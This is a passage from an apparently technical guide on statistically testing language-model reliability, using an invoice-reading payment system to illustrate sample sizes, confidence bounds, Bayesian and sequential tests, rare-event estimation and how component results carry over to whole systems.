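The true number of changes could be higher or lower, because no provider confirmed a specific one. Two said they couldn't share details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether a change made the model worse, so it is best used to decide when to run a proper test. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a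 large gateway to hosted models, return the necessary probabilities. If an endpoint doesn't return them, the company can rerun a few dozen fixed invoices every night and look for unusual differences.

### Run-to-run variation

A model can also give different answers to the same input with everything unchanged. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each word with some randomness. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes that randomness, but Chauvin and colleagues describe two causes that remain. Servers process requests in batches, so other customers' requests can slightly affect the calculation, and successive requests may go to different hardware.

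Nilayam and Nayak set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, but in 92.4% of System P's pairs of runs on the same input, at least one stage still produced different outputs. Many of these differences may have been harmless rewording, but in 12.9% of pairs the system made different decisions about what to do next. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a fixed seed also doesn't stop the provider from replacing the model.

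The company can still estimate p, which already averages over the model's randomness. Running each of 5,000 sampled invoices once is enough, and it gives a more precise estimate than running 500 invoices ten times each. But the tester can't retry a failed invoice and count the second answer, because the system pays on the first. Spreading the test over several days, including busy hours, also makes sense in case the load on the provider's servers affects the results.

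Variation matters more when comparing two versions. If a new prompt fixes two invoices and breaks one, the company should first rerun the old prompt, because the old prompt's results might change in the same way between runs.

### Monitoring after release

After release, the mix of inputs is the easiest thing to monitor, because nobody has to score anything. If 10% of invoices are scans, the company should see about 50 scans among its 500 invoices a month, usually give or take 13. If the share rises to 25%, it will see about 125, and the increase will be obvious within a month and probably within a week.

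Finding the same problem by scoring outputs takes much longer. If a clerk checks 100 randomly chosen invoices a month, the average number of failures found will rise from 0.8 to 1.7, and that increase could take half a year to distinguish from chance. Sampled scoring is still necessary, because counting scans won't reveal a change in the model.

In their daily work, the clerks also find model errors among the invoices that the purchase-order check holds. At p = 0.78%, they should find three or four a month, and at 1.65% about seven. Recording these errors takes almost no effort. But this count won't rise if a new model version makes more errors of the kind the check misses, so the random sample has to include invoices that the system has already paid.

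Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking abstentions and human overrides, and choosing a detection method based on the consequences of false alarms and late discovery. A monthly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

Failure counts also need a denominator. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 cases in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during public road tests in California. The companies rank differently by total cases than by cases per mile driven. Similarly, eight misread invoices in September may be no worse than four in March if the company received twice as many invoices in September, or if more of them were scans.

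The company should decide before release what will trigger a new test or calculation. For the invoice reader, it might choose these:

- any planned change to the model, prompt, settings, tools or upstream programs;
- a signal that the hosted model has changed;
- more than 60 scans in a month, which is 12% of invoices (this will sometimes happen by chance, but the first response is only to recalculate p);
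- nine or more misread invoices among those held in a month, which would happen in only about 1% of months at p = 0.78%;
- a fixed review date, even if nothing seems to have changed.

For planned changes, *Test Before You Deploy* proposes an automatic gate that blocks an update until it meets preset standards. This works only if the company can keep using the old version in the meantime, which is another reason to pin the model.

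In systems with many stages, retesting everything after each change can be a lot of work. Nilayam and Nayak suggest running a fixed set of inputs before and after a change, measuring how much the changed stage's output has shifted, and retesting a later stage only if the shift exceeds a limit. They use past traces to set that limit at the point where the later stage's output usually starts to vary more than it does when nothing has changed. This saves work, but it is safe only if small changes are harmless. For the invoice reader, a single wrong digit in an account number is a complete failure, so the company should retest whenever an account number changes.

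### What failure-free use adds

A few months without a wrong payment are weaker evidence that the system works than a manager may think. Even if the system made wrong payments at twice the target rate, more than a third of months would have none. A full year without any would be strong evidence that the rate is lower than that, but only if the company discovers every wrong payment. It probably won't, because suppliers have less reason to complain when they are overpaid than when they are underpaid.

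A clean record alone is also weak evidence about p, because the purchase-order check may have caught the model's mistakes. The record loses its value when the mix of invoices or the configuration changes, for instance if the provider replaces the model.

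## How many trials it takes to show that a threshold is met

The simplest acceptance test is to run the model on n invoices and accept it only if it reads every one correctly. A model whose true failure rate is exactly p\* passes with probability (1 − p\*)ⁿ. To keep this at or below 5%, the company needs

(1 − p\*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p\*)

For the invoice reader's threshold of 0.9%, n is 332. When p\* is small, 3/p\* is close enough for planning.

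Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a model at or above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. A model that has passed can still be less than 95% likely to be good enough. For example, if nine in ten of the models the company tries have a failure rate of 0.9% and the rest have a rate of 0.3%, more than half of the models that pass will not be good enough.

The test can also reject a model that meets the threshold. A model that fails on 0.3% of invoices, a third of the threshold, has only about a 37% chance of processing 332 without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate of about 0.03%.

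Engineers often use zero-failure tests for hardware that is expensive to test. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply the method to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where letting a minor buy alcohol breaks the law and stopping an adult only causes a delay. They run the software on a set of minors and then set the age cut-off just above the highest estimate, so the software is certain to pass. In one simulation with 600 minors, a single outlier pushed the cut-off to 26.9 years, and only 71% of adults got through without a manual check. They acknowledge that choosing the cut-off after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is. The invoice company would have the same problem if it adjusted the prompt until the model read all 332 invoices correctly, so it needs test invoices that nobody used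 to write the prompt.

### Allowing a few failures

A company that is willing to test more invoices can tolerate some failures with the same 95% confidence:

| Threshold p\* | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.9% | 332 | 526 | 698 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
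| 0.001% | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |

At a threshold of 0.9%, the model with a failure rate of 0.3% passes 53% of the time if the company allows one failure and 65% if it allows two. With 1,015 invoices and four allowed failures, it passes 81% of the time. The extra invoices make the company less likely to reject a good model without making it more likely to accept a bad one.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to allow no failures. In their view, an allowance mixes up tolerance for real errors with tolerance for flawed test items, and a clean test set with no allowance is more transparent. That makes sense for age checks, where testing is cheap and the regulator wants no minors served. The invoice company already decided how many errors it can tolerate when it derived p\*, so its only reason to prefer the first column is cost.

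### Exact bounds, and why the normal approximation misleads

Often the clerks have time to label only a set number of invoices. The company can then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from the number of failures it found. The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. After k failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time.

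The model passes with three failures in 1,000 invoices, where the bound is 0.77%, but narrowly fails with four, where the bound is 0.91%. With no failures in n invoices, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so the test is the same as the zero-failure test.

Two details can cause confusion:

- Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end leaves only 2.5% above it. A company that compares that number with p\* needs 409 clean invoices instead of 332.
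- Failures come in whole numbers, so a slightly larger sample can make things worse for a good model. With 400 invoices the company still can't allow a failure, and the model with a rate of 0.3% passes only 30% of the time. It is better to pick a sample size from the table.

The formula in most introductory textbooks uses a normal approximation instead. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and p̂ is the observed share of failures. If there are no failures, the standard error and the bound are both zero, even after only ten invoices. With one failure in 332, the formula gives a bound of 0.80%, so the model passes, but the exact bound is 1.42%. A company using this formula on 332 invoices would accept a model whose true failure rate is at the threshold about 20% of the time, four times as often as it intended.

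### Stopping early

A tester who finds one failure in the first 332 invoices will be tempted to continue to 526, and after a second failure to 698. Each of these tests alone has a 5% chance of passing a model at the threshold, but giving the model three chances to pass raises the overall probability to about 9%.

Sequential tests let the company check the results after every invoice without raising the test's error rate. In one version, the tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.997/0.991 (about 1.006) after every correct answer and by 0.3/0.9 (one third) after every failure. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 0.3% failure rate divided by its probability at a 0.9% failure rate. If the true failure rate is 0.9% or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the company can accept the model as soon as it does.

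This takes 497 clean invoices, half as many again as the fixed test, and each failure adds about 182 more. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% passes after about 1,100 invoices on average. The company can also stop the test if the score falls to 0.1, and a model with that 0.3% rate would be rejected this way at most 10% of the time. Three failures in the first 160 invoices are enough to bring the score that low, so the company usually detects a really bad model quickly and saves labelling costs.

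Statisticians call a score of this kind an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models and likewise rejects the hypothesis once the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable error rate. It chooses the most informative test items first. *Cer-Eval* (2025) also picks its test items one after another, and one goal it considers is deciding with 95% confidence whether a model's error exceeds a threshold.

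Another approach is to keep a confidence interval that is valid at every sample size and stop testing when it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for repeated answers to a single prompt. But it builds its interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which is a poor choice for rare failures because the interval is no narrower when the failure rate is low. Even a one-time test based on this inequality would need about 18,500 clean invoices to show that a threshold of 0.9% is met.

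All of this assumes that the invoices come in random order and that the model stays the same. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian stopping rule, warns that drift in the model or adaptive selection of items can invalidate the decision to stop. A tester who works through the clean PDFs before the scans might accept the model without testing it on any scans.

### When trials are not independent

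The calculations so far treat the trials as independent. If the company has only 34 labelled invoices and runs each one ten times, it has 340 results but may have little more information than 34 would give. In the extreme case, where the model always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice, a model that fails on 0.9% of invoices would pass all 340 runs about 74% of the time.

Real models can come close to this extreme. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 257 short programming tasks. It solved 47.1% on the first attempt and 49.4% at least once in three attempts, so it failed all three attempts on nearly every task it failed on the first. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 85% at least once in three attempts.

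Items from one document cause the same problem. If a supplier sends 20 invoices as one crooked scan, the model may misread all of them. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same group. For 1,000 invoices that arrived in 50 e-mails of 20 each, with ρ = 0.3, this gives only about 149.

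The company can mostly avoid the problem by drawing invoices individually at random from the whole year's archive, because the sample will then rarely include two invoices from the same e-mail. It doesn't matter that some invoices are harder than others, since each random draw has the same probability p of being one that the model gets wrong.

Researchers who can't avoid grouped trials often use clustered standard errors, which widen the confidence interval to allow for correlation within each group. Miller recommended them for language model evaluations in a 2024 paper that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues discuss. They are useful for benchmark scores, but Miller's intervals rely on the normal approximation, so they are also unreliable when there are only a few failures.

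### What pass^k adds to an average

Testers can still use repeated runs of the same task to estimate pass^k, the probability that the model succeeds on all of k attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. It is easily confused with pass@k, which requires at least one success in k attempts. If q(x) is the probability of failure on input x, pass^k is the average of (1 − q(x))^k. A tester who has run a task r times with c successes can estimate that task's term in the average as C(c, k)/C(r, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. For example, with nine successes in ten runs, the estimate for k = 2 is 36/45, or 80%.

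One model might always misread the same 1% of invoices, while another has a 1% chance of misreading any invoice. Both have p = 1%, but pass^8 is 99% for the first and about 92% for the second. A low pass^8 at the same p therefore means that the failures are spread over many inputs, and running the model twice and comparing the answers would catch many of them. A second run would catch none of the first model's errors, because it would misread the same invoices again.

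The payment system reads each invoice once, so the threshold depends only on p. Pass^k matters more when nearly identical invoices recur. If a landlord sends the same one-page invoice every month, the first model will get it either right or wrong all twelve times. For both models, the chance of paying k *different* invoices all correctly is (1 − p)^k.

### Bayesian tests

A Bayesian test gives the probability that the model is good enough, which is what managers usually want to know. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, distinguish this from classical confidence. Classical 95% confidence means that software with a failure rate above the required limit would pass all its tests at most 5% of the time. Bayesian confidence is the probability, given the test results, that the failure rate is below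 that limit. To calculate it, the assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about the failure rate before the test, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the results, giving a posterior distribution.

The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution, because it is simple to update. A Beta(α, β) prior becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k) after k failures in n trials. If the company starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all failure rates as equally likely, it needs 331 clean invoices to be 95% sure that p is below 0.9%, almost exactly the classical number.

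A different prior can change the result a lot. If last year's model read 299 invoices without an error and the company counts them as evidence about this year's model, it needs only 32 more. This would be reasonable if the two models were known to behave alike, but the company is running the test because it doesn't know that.

Conservative Bayesian inference tries to avoid priors that claim too much. The assessor states only what they can justify, such as "I am 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.3%", and the method finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the lowest confidence in the result. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts the 75% at exactly 0.3% and the rest just above the threshold. The assessor's confidence after n clean trials is then

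θ(1 − ε)ⁿ/[θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p\*)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence and ε is the failure rate that it refers to. With θ = 75% and ε = 0.3%, the company needs 306 clean invoices to reach 95%. With θ = 50%, it needs 488.

The most pessimistic prior depends on the claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly, given its past successes and failures. They point out that the most pessimistic prior for this prediction differs from the one for an upper bound on the failure rate. A company that wants to claim that its system will handle all 500 of next month's invoices correctly therefore can't reuse the calculation for p\*.

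### When a clean test lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao apply the conservative approach to cases where the assessor isn't sure that the trials are independent. They describe dependence with a single number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals the failure rate, the trials are independent, and if it is higher, failures and successes come in clusters. When λ is 1, the software repeats its first result forever, so software with a failure rate of 0.9% would pass a test of any length 99.1% of the time.

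Even a small suspicion of this kind can keep an assessor from ever reaching 95% confidence. If the assessor who is 75% confident that p is at most 0.3% also has a 1% suspicion that the tests are positively correlated, then in the worst case their confidence that p is below 0.9% peaks at about 93% after some 430 clean invoices. It then falls to 79% after 1,000 and 16% after 2,000.

A model that fails on 0.3% of invoices would almost never read 2,000 in a row correctly. If it seems to have done so, a problem with the test becomes more plausible. For instance, the invoices may all have been easy, or the scoring program may mark everything as correct.

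Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example with 100,000 clean tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor puts a probability of 0.35% on positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. The exception is software that might be perfect, which is plausible for a very simple reactor protection system but not for a language model. Confidence in such software never falls during clean testing, although it levels off below 100%.

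A few failures can help, because they show that the test can detect failures and that the software doesn't just repeat its first result. Confidence can then approach 100%, though each failure requires many more trials.

The size of the effect depends on how little the assessor is willing to assume about the error rate. The worst prior puts all the good models at exactly 0.3%, and an assessor who could justify some belief in a rate of 0.01% would find 2,000 clean invoices much less suspicious. The company can address the underlying worry fairly easily by slipping some wrong outputs into the results to see whether the scorer flags them, and by checking that the sample contains as many scans as it should.

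### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for LLMs), a method that combines Bayesian estimation with the operational profile. It divides the model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It shares information between subdomains of the same domain but treats the domains as independent.

For an invoice reader, the subdomains might be clean PDFs, scans and photographs. If the company has tested 500 scans and only 20 photographs, the method moves its estimate for photographs towards the results for the other two groups, because it assumes that the model uses similar skills for all three. As the company tests more photographs, the estimate comes to depend mostly on the photograph results.

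The model has three layers:

1. The number of correct answers in subdomain j of domain i follows a binomial distribution with success probability θᵢⱼ.
2. The θᵢⱼ of a domain come from a shared distribution, Beta(μᵢνᵢ, (1 − μᵢ)νᵢ). Here μᵢ is the expected success rate in the domain, and νᵢ describes how tightly the subdomains cluster around it.
3. μᵢ has a Beta(aᵢ, bᵢ) prior and νᵢ a Gamma(cᵢ, dᵢ) prior.

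The priors are "imprecise" because the assessor gives a range for each of a, b, c and d instead of a single value. An assessor who believes that a model gets 80–90% of reasoning tasks right, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had seen 30 to 100 results, would use 24 to 90 for a and 3 to 20 for b. The method calculates the posterior for many combinations within the ranges and reports the highest and lowest curves. If the two curves are far apart, the conclusion depends on the prior and the assessor needs more data.

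The method computes the overall success rate by weighting each subdomain and domain by its share of actual use. The probability that the next n tasks all succeed is this rate raised to the power n, averaged over the posterior to account for uncertainty about the rate.

The experiments used four models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5. Two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks, weighted by their size, represented real use. The estimated chance of success on the next task was between 80% and 87%, and the chance of succeeding on every task dropped sharply for longer runs. At 87%, for example, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 25%.

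To check the method's accuracy, the researchers also simulated data from a system with a known success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated results and the correct operational profile, HIP-LLM gave a median between 57.4% and 58.2%, depending on the prior. A much simpler model, with a separate uniform prior for each subdomain, gave 57.8%. The 90% intervals were also similar, at 54.5–61.0% for HIP-LLM and 54.9–60.6% for the simple model. In this test, HIP-LLM's estimate was therefore no better than the simple model's, but HIP-LLM did show how much the prior mattered.

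With 19,000 results, the methods other than HIP-LLM nearly agreed. The published figures for HIP-LLM can't all be right, because its medians lie outside its 90% intervals for two of the three operational profiles.

The researchers' method, like their definition of reliability, applies only to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because the binomial distribution in the first layer requires independent outcomes. They suggest treating a long session with memory or tools as a single trial that succeeds or fails as a whole.

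The researchers examined the effect of memory by asking 300 reading questions in one continuous session, during which the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. To represent this effect, they raised the success rate for the questions from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%, and the overall estimates shifted smoothly. This is weak evidence that the method still works when answers depend on one another, because they changed the success rate but still treated the answers as independent.

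HIP-LLM also assumes perfect scoring, and its experiments involved failure rates of around 10–55%. With a threshold of 0.9%, a test may produce only two or three failures, so the ranges chosen for the priors would probably matter much more.

### Rates too low to test

The sample sizes in the table grow in proportion to 1/p\*, which makes some thresholds impractical to test. At 0.001%, the model would have to process 299,572 invoices without an error, and the company would need 50 years to accumulate that many. If the company had them, the model could process them in an afternoon, but a clerk would need about 5,000 hours to label them at a minute each. A few wrong labels would also make a perfect model fail the test.

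Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. For the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the target for the secondary protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 46,050 failure-free tests. According to Salako and Zhao, the secondary system was hardwired, and the software-based primary system had a less strict target of one failure in 1,000 demands.

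Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both from 1993, are the classic papers on the limit. Both cover targets like 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the same as the railway limit van Veen describes. To show with 95% confidence that software meets this target, it has to run for about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once reduces this to 342 years.

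Littlewood and Strigini also showed that a good record is weak evidence about the distant future. An assessor who starts with no real knowledge and then sees the software work for some period should give it only about a 50% chance of working for another period of the same length. The beta prior gives the same result for invoices. Starting from Beta(1, 1), the probability that the next m invoices are all clean after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 332 clean invoices, the chance of another 332 is 333/665, or about 50%.

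Prior evidence can reduce the number of tests, but at these rates the assessor would have to rely on it almost entirely and justify it by some other means. Combining several components doesn't easily solve the problem either, because they may fail on the same demands. If a threshold turns out to be untestable, the invoice company's simpler option is to strengthen the purchase-order check until the model needs to meet only a threshold that it can confirm with a few hundred or a few thousand invoices.

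### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

A failure that happens once in a million times matters to the developer of a model that answers billions of requests, but hardly to a company with 6,000 invoices a year. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour which never appeared during development can become common enough to notice after release. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where ordinary sampling would take too much computation. Researchers have tried several ways around this.

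**Importance sampling** makes the failure more common in the test and then corrects for this. The tester samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, and weights each failure by its real probability divided by its probability under the proposal. If a harmful answer has a real probability of one in a million and the proposal raises this to one in a hundred, 10,000 samples will contain about 100 such answers. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is one in a million, with an error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million answers for the same precision.

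*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies this to the possible answers to one fixed prompt and explains how it can go wrong. If the proposal rarely produces a kind of failure that the real model does produce, the correction for that failure becomes very large. In the example, a second kind of failure might have a real probability of two in a million but only one in ten million under the proposal. It will almost certainly not appear in 10,000 samples, and the estimate will then be a third of the true value, with nothing in the data to suggest a problem. If it appears once, it counts as 20 failures, and the estimate jumps to 0.2%.

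Searching for rare inputs instead of rare answers has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest behaviours, and therefore returns an estimate of zero. The method also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for real invoices. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates that handles zeros and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, as a safety assessor would want.

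In **splitting**, the tester breaks the rare event into stages that are each fairly likely, such as six stages with a probability of one in ten each, and multiplies their estimated probabilities. This needs no proposal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method. The original model writes many answers in parallel, and the method periodically shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem, based on signals from inside the model, to be heading for the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and more reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. A customer who reaches the model only through a provider's server usually can't see those signals.

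**Extrapolation** estimates the tail from more common results. Wu and Hilton compared it with importance sampling on small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer for each of a moderate number of prompts, then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict how high the probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The forecasts held up for sets up to a thousand times larger. They rely on the pattern continuing and on the later prompts coming from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

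These methods are better at showing that a model misses a threshold than that it meets one. If importance sampling finds enough failures to put p above p\*, the company can reject the model. But a low estimate may only mean that the sampling missed some kind of failure, and the usual error bars don't account for that. Several of the methods also estimate q(x) for a single prompt, while the threshold applies to p, the average over everything the suppliers send.

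## When a component result holds for the whole system

Suppose the invoice reader passes its test, so the company can be confident that p is below p\*. That shows that the payment system meets its target only if the following are also true:

1. The pass-fail criterion covers everything that later parts of the system take from the model's output.
2. Failures that the company counts together have similar consequences.
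3. The check misses the same share of this model's errors as the calculation of p\* assumed.
4. The model's outputs don't change what happens to later invoices.
5. The company has separately shown that the rest of the system works.

Each of these can be false while the model passes every test the company gives it.

### How a passed test can mislead

The criterion can become incomplete when someone changes another part of the system. Suppose the company adds a rule that refuses to pay the same invoice number twice. The model already returns the invoice number, but the criterion covers only the amount and the account number. If the model drops a leading zero from the invoice number on a second copy, the tester counts both readings as correct, and the company pays twice. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways LLM applications fail, including a similar one in which a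 well-formed output breaks a business rule and nothing signals an error.

Counting different failures together can hide a change in the mix. Suppose the model misreads 0.8% of invoices, half of them in the amount and half in the account number, and the check misses 16% of wrong amounts but only 4% of wrong account numbers. The check then misses 10% of errors overall, and the system fails on 0.09% of invoices. If a new prompt leaves the misread rate at 0.8% but four in five errors are now in the amount, the check misses 13.6% of errors and the system fails on 0.12% of invoices, which is over the target. Separate thresholds for the two fields would prevent this.

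An error on one invoice can affect later payments if the system stores the model's output. Suppose the payment code saves the account number from a new supplier's first invoice and uses it for every later payment. If the model misreads that number, later payments also go to the wrong account, even if the model reads those invoices correctly. If the supplier is paid monthly and complains after three months, one misreading has misdirected three payments, but a test that scores each invoice separately counts only one failure.

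The rest of the system can also get worse without affecting the model's score. If an update to the payment code raises the rate of wrong payments not caused by the model from 0.01% to 0.06%, a model that misreads 0.5% of invoices is no longer accurate enough for the system, which now fails on about 0.11% of invoices.

### A better model that makes the system worse

A change in the check's miss rate is probably the easiest problem to overlook, because it can come with a real improvement in the model. Suppose the company's current model misreads 0.9% of invoices, exactly the threshold, and the check misses 10% of those errors. A new model misreads only 0.45%. The current model's errors are typically garbled digits, which usually make the amount very different from the one on the purchase order. The new model rarely garbles digits but sometimes picks the wrong figure from the page, such as the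 total before freight, which is often within the check's tolerance. As a result, the check misses 40% of the new model's errors.

| Per 6,000 invoices | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread | 54 | 27 |
| Misread and held by the check | about 49 | about 16 |
| Misread and paid | about 5 | about 11 |
| Wrong payments, including other causes | 6 | about 11 |

The system's failure rate rises to

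0.0045 × 0.4 + 0.9955 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.19%

which is nearly twice the 0.1% target, although the model has half the error rate that the old threshold allowed. With a miss rate of 40%, p\* is only about 0.23%. At an error rate of 0.45%, the new model would have been acceptable if the check had missed no more than 20% of its errors.

The clerks would be unlikely to notice, because they see only the errors that the check holds. These fall from about 49 a year to 16, so the new model looks three times as good to them as the old one.

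There is good evidence that better models can make errors that are harder to catch, at least when another language model does the checking. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge the solutions without seeing the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. With this judge, the stronger model would let through fewer wrong answers than the weaker one only if it made less than about 39% as many errors.

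The same pattern appeared with nearly all the judges. It doesn't seem to come from strong models failing only on hard problems, since the researchers compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong. Weak models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to build a consistent argument on an early error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking the individual steps of difficult mathematical solutions, found the same pattern with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. All three caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than errors by the other two.

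Filtering answers with another model can remove much of a better model's advantage. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

These results don't show how the purchase-order check would behave, because it compares two fields with an independent record and a persuasive argument can't affect its result. The fourfold increase in the invoice example is also steeper than the one Zhou and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-72B. But the company has no good reason to assume the miss rate will stay the same, and measuring it again takes little effort.

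Improving one part can also make the system worse when the next part is a model instead of a check. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call an improvement self-defeating if it makes a later model worse even after engineers retrain that model on the new outputs. In one illustration, the first model places each example on a plane, and the second separates two classes with a straight line. A better first model puts the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line can no longer separate them well. They also report self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images.

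### Contracts between parts

Engineers can write down what the parts of a system need from one another as *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract has two halves: what the part presupposes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it promises if those presuppositions hold. If they don't hold, the part promises nothing. For the payment system, the contracts might look like this:

| Part | Promises | Presupposes |
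| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that splits e-mails | One complete invoice per document | Attachments are in a format it can open |
| Invoice reader | At most 0.9% of invoices misread | Complete invoices, in the mix that the company tested |
| Purchase-order check | At most 10% of the reader's errors get through | Errors like those used to measure the miss rate, and orders no less complete |
| Payment code | One payment of the given amount to the given account | The amount is before any early-payment discount |

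To combine the parts, an engineer has to show that each part's assumptions follow from another part's guarantee or from a verified fact. The model swap fails this test. The check relies on the reader's errors being of a certain kind, but the reader is only guaranteed to make few errors. A new model's errors may be harder to catch, so the company has to measure this every time it changes the model.

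Contracts work best when software can check them, which is easy for an output's format but not for its content. Wu and colleagues argue that learned models rarely behave like ordinary software modules because they have no explicit specification of what they do. In one of their examples, an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike. That change would ruin a later model that uses its output to tell breeds apart, yet the image model would still meet a contract that required only separating cats from dogs.

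Natural language makes the problem worse, because one component can write a phrase in one sense and another can interpret it differently. Suppose the invoice reader adds "account number confirmed" when the number appears twice on the page. If another model interprets this as "confirmed by the supplier", it might skip a check. Both interpretations are reasonable, and no format check would catch the difference.

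Numbers can change meaning in the same way. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one part of a system passes a signal such as a confidence score to another, what the score is about can change, and so can the decision it supports. In the paper's example, an employee asks an assistant whether she may approve an exception to company policy for a contractor's laptop. The assistant finds passages about employees but little about contractors. A high confidence score for the drafted answer might mean only that the draft matches those passages, so treating it as evidence that the policy covers contractors would be a mistake.

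Xia and colleagues describe such a signal fully by recording what it concerns, how it is used, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. A company could put the same details in a contract. But Xia and colleagues list formal methods for combining parts as an open problem. A written contract for free text will also usually need testing on examples. The invoice company can avoid much of this difficulty by dropping the remarks and passing only the amount and account number between parts.

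### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable parts don't guarantee it. One of her examples is an accident at a chemical plant, where a computer followed its instructions at a moment when they were unsafe. The computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water for a reactor. Its programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, it should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water when it received a warning of low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and left the controls alone, so the water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped into the air.

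The payment system could fail in a similar way. The reader might leave an illegible account number blank, as the company told it to. The check would then skip the comparison because a number is missing, and the payment code would fill in an account that the supplier no longer uses. Each part would have worked as designed, and a test of the reader alone might have given it credit for not guessing.

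Leveson's argument shows that testing the reader, however thoroughly, cannot establish that the system is safe. The component test is still necessary, because a reader that misreads 5% of invoices would cause too many wrong payments however well the parts fit together. Leveson also argues that high component reliability isn't always necessary for safety, which is true when the rest of the system can absorb the failures. Before relying on this, the company needs to know how often the reader fails and how many failures the rest of the system can absorb.

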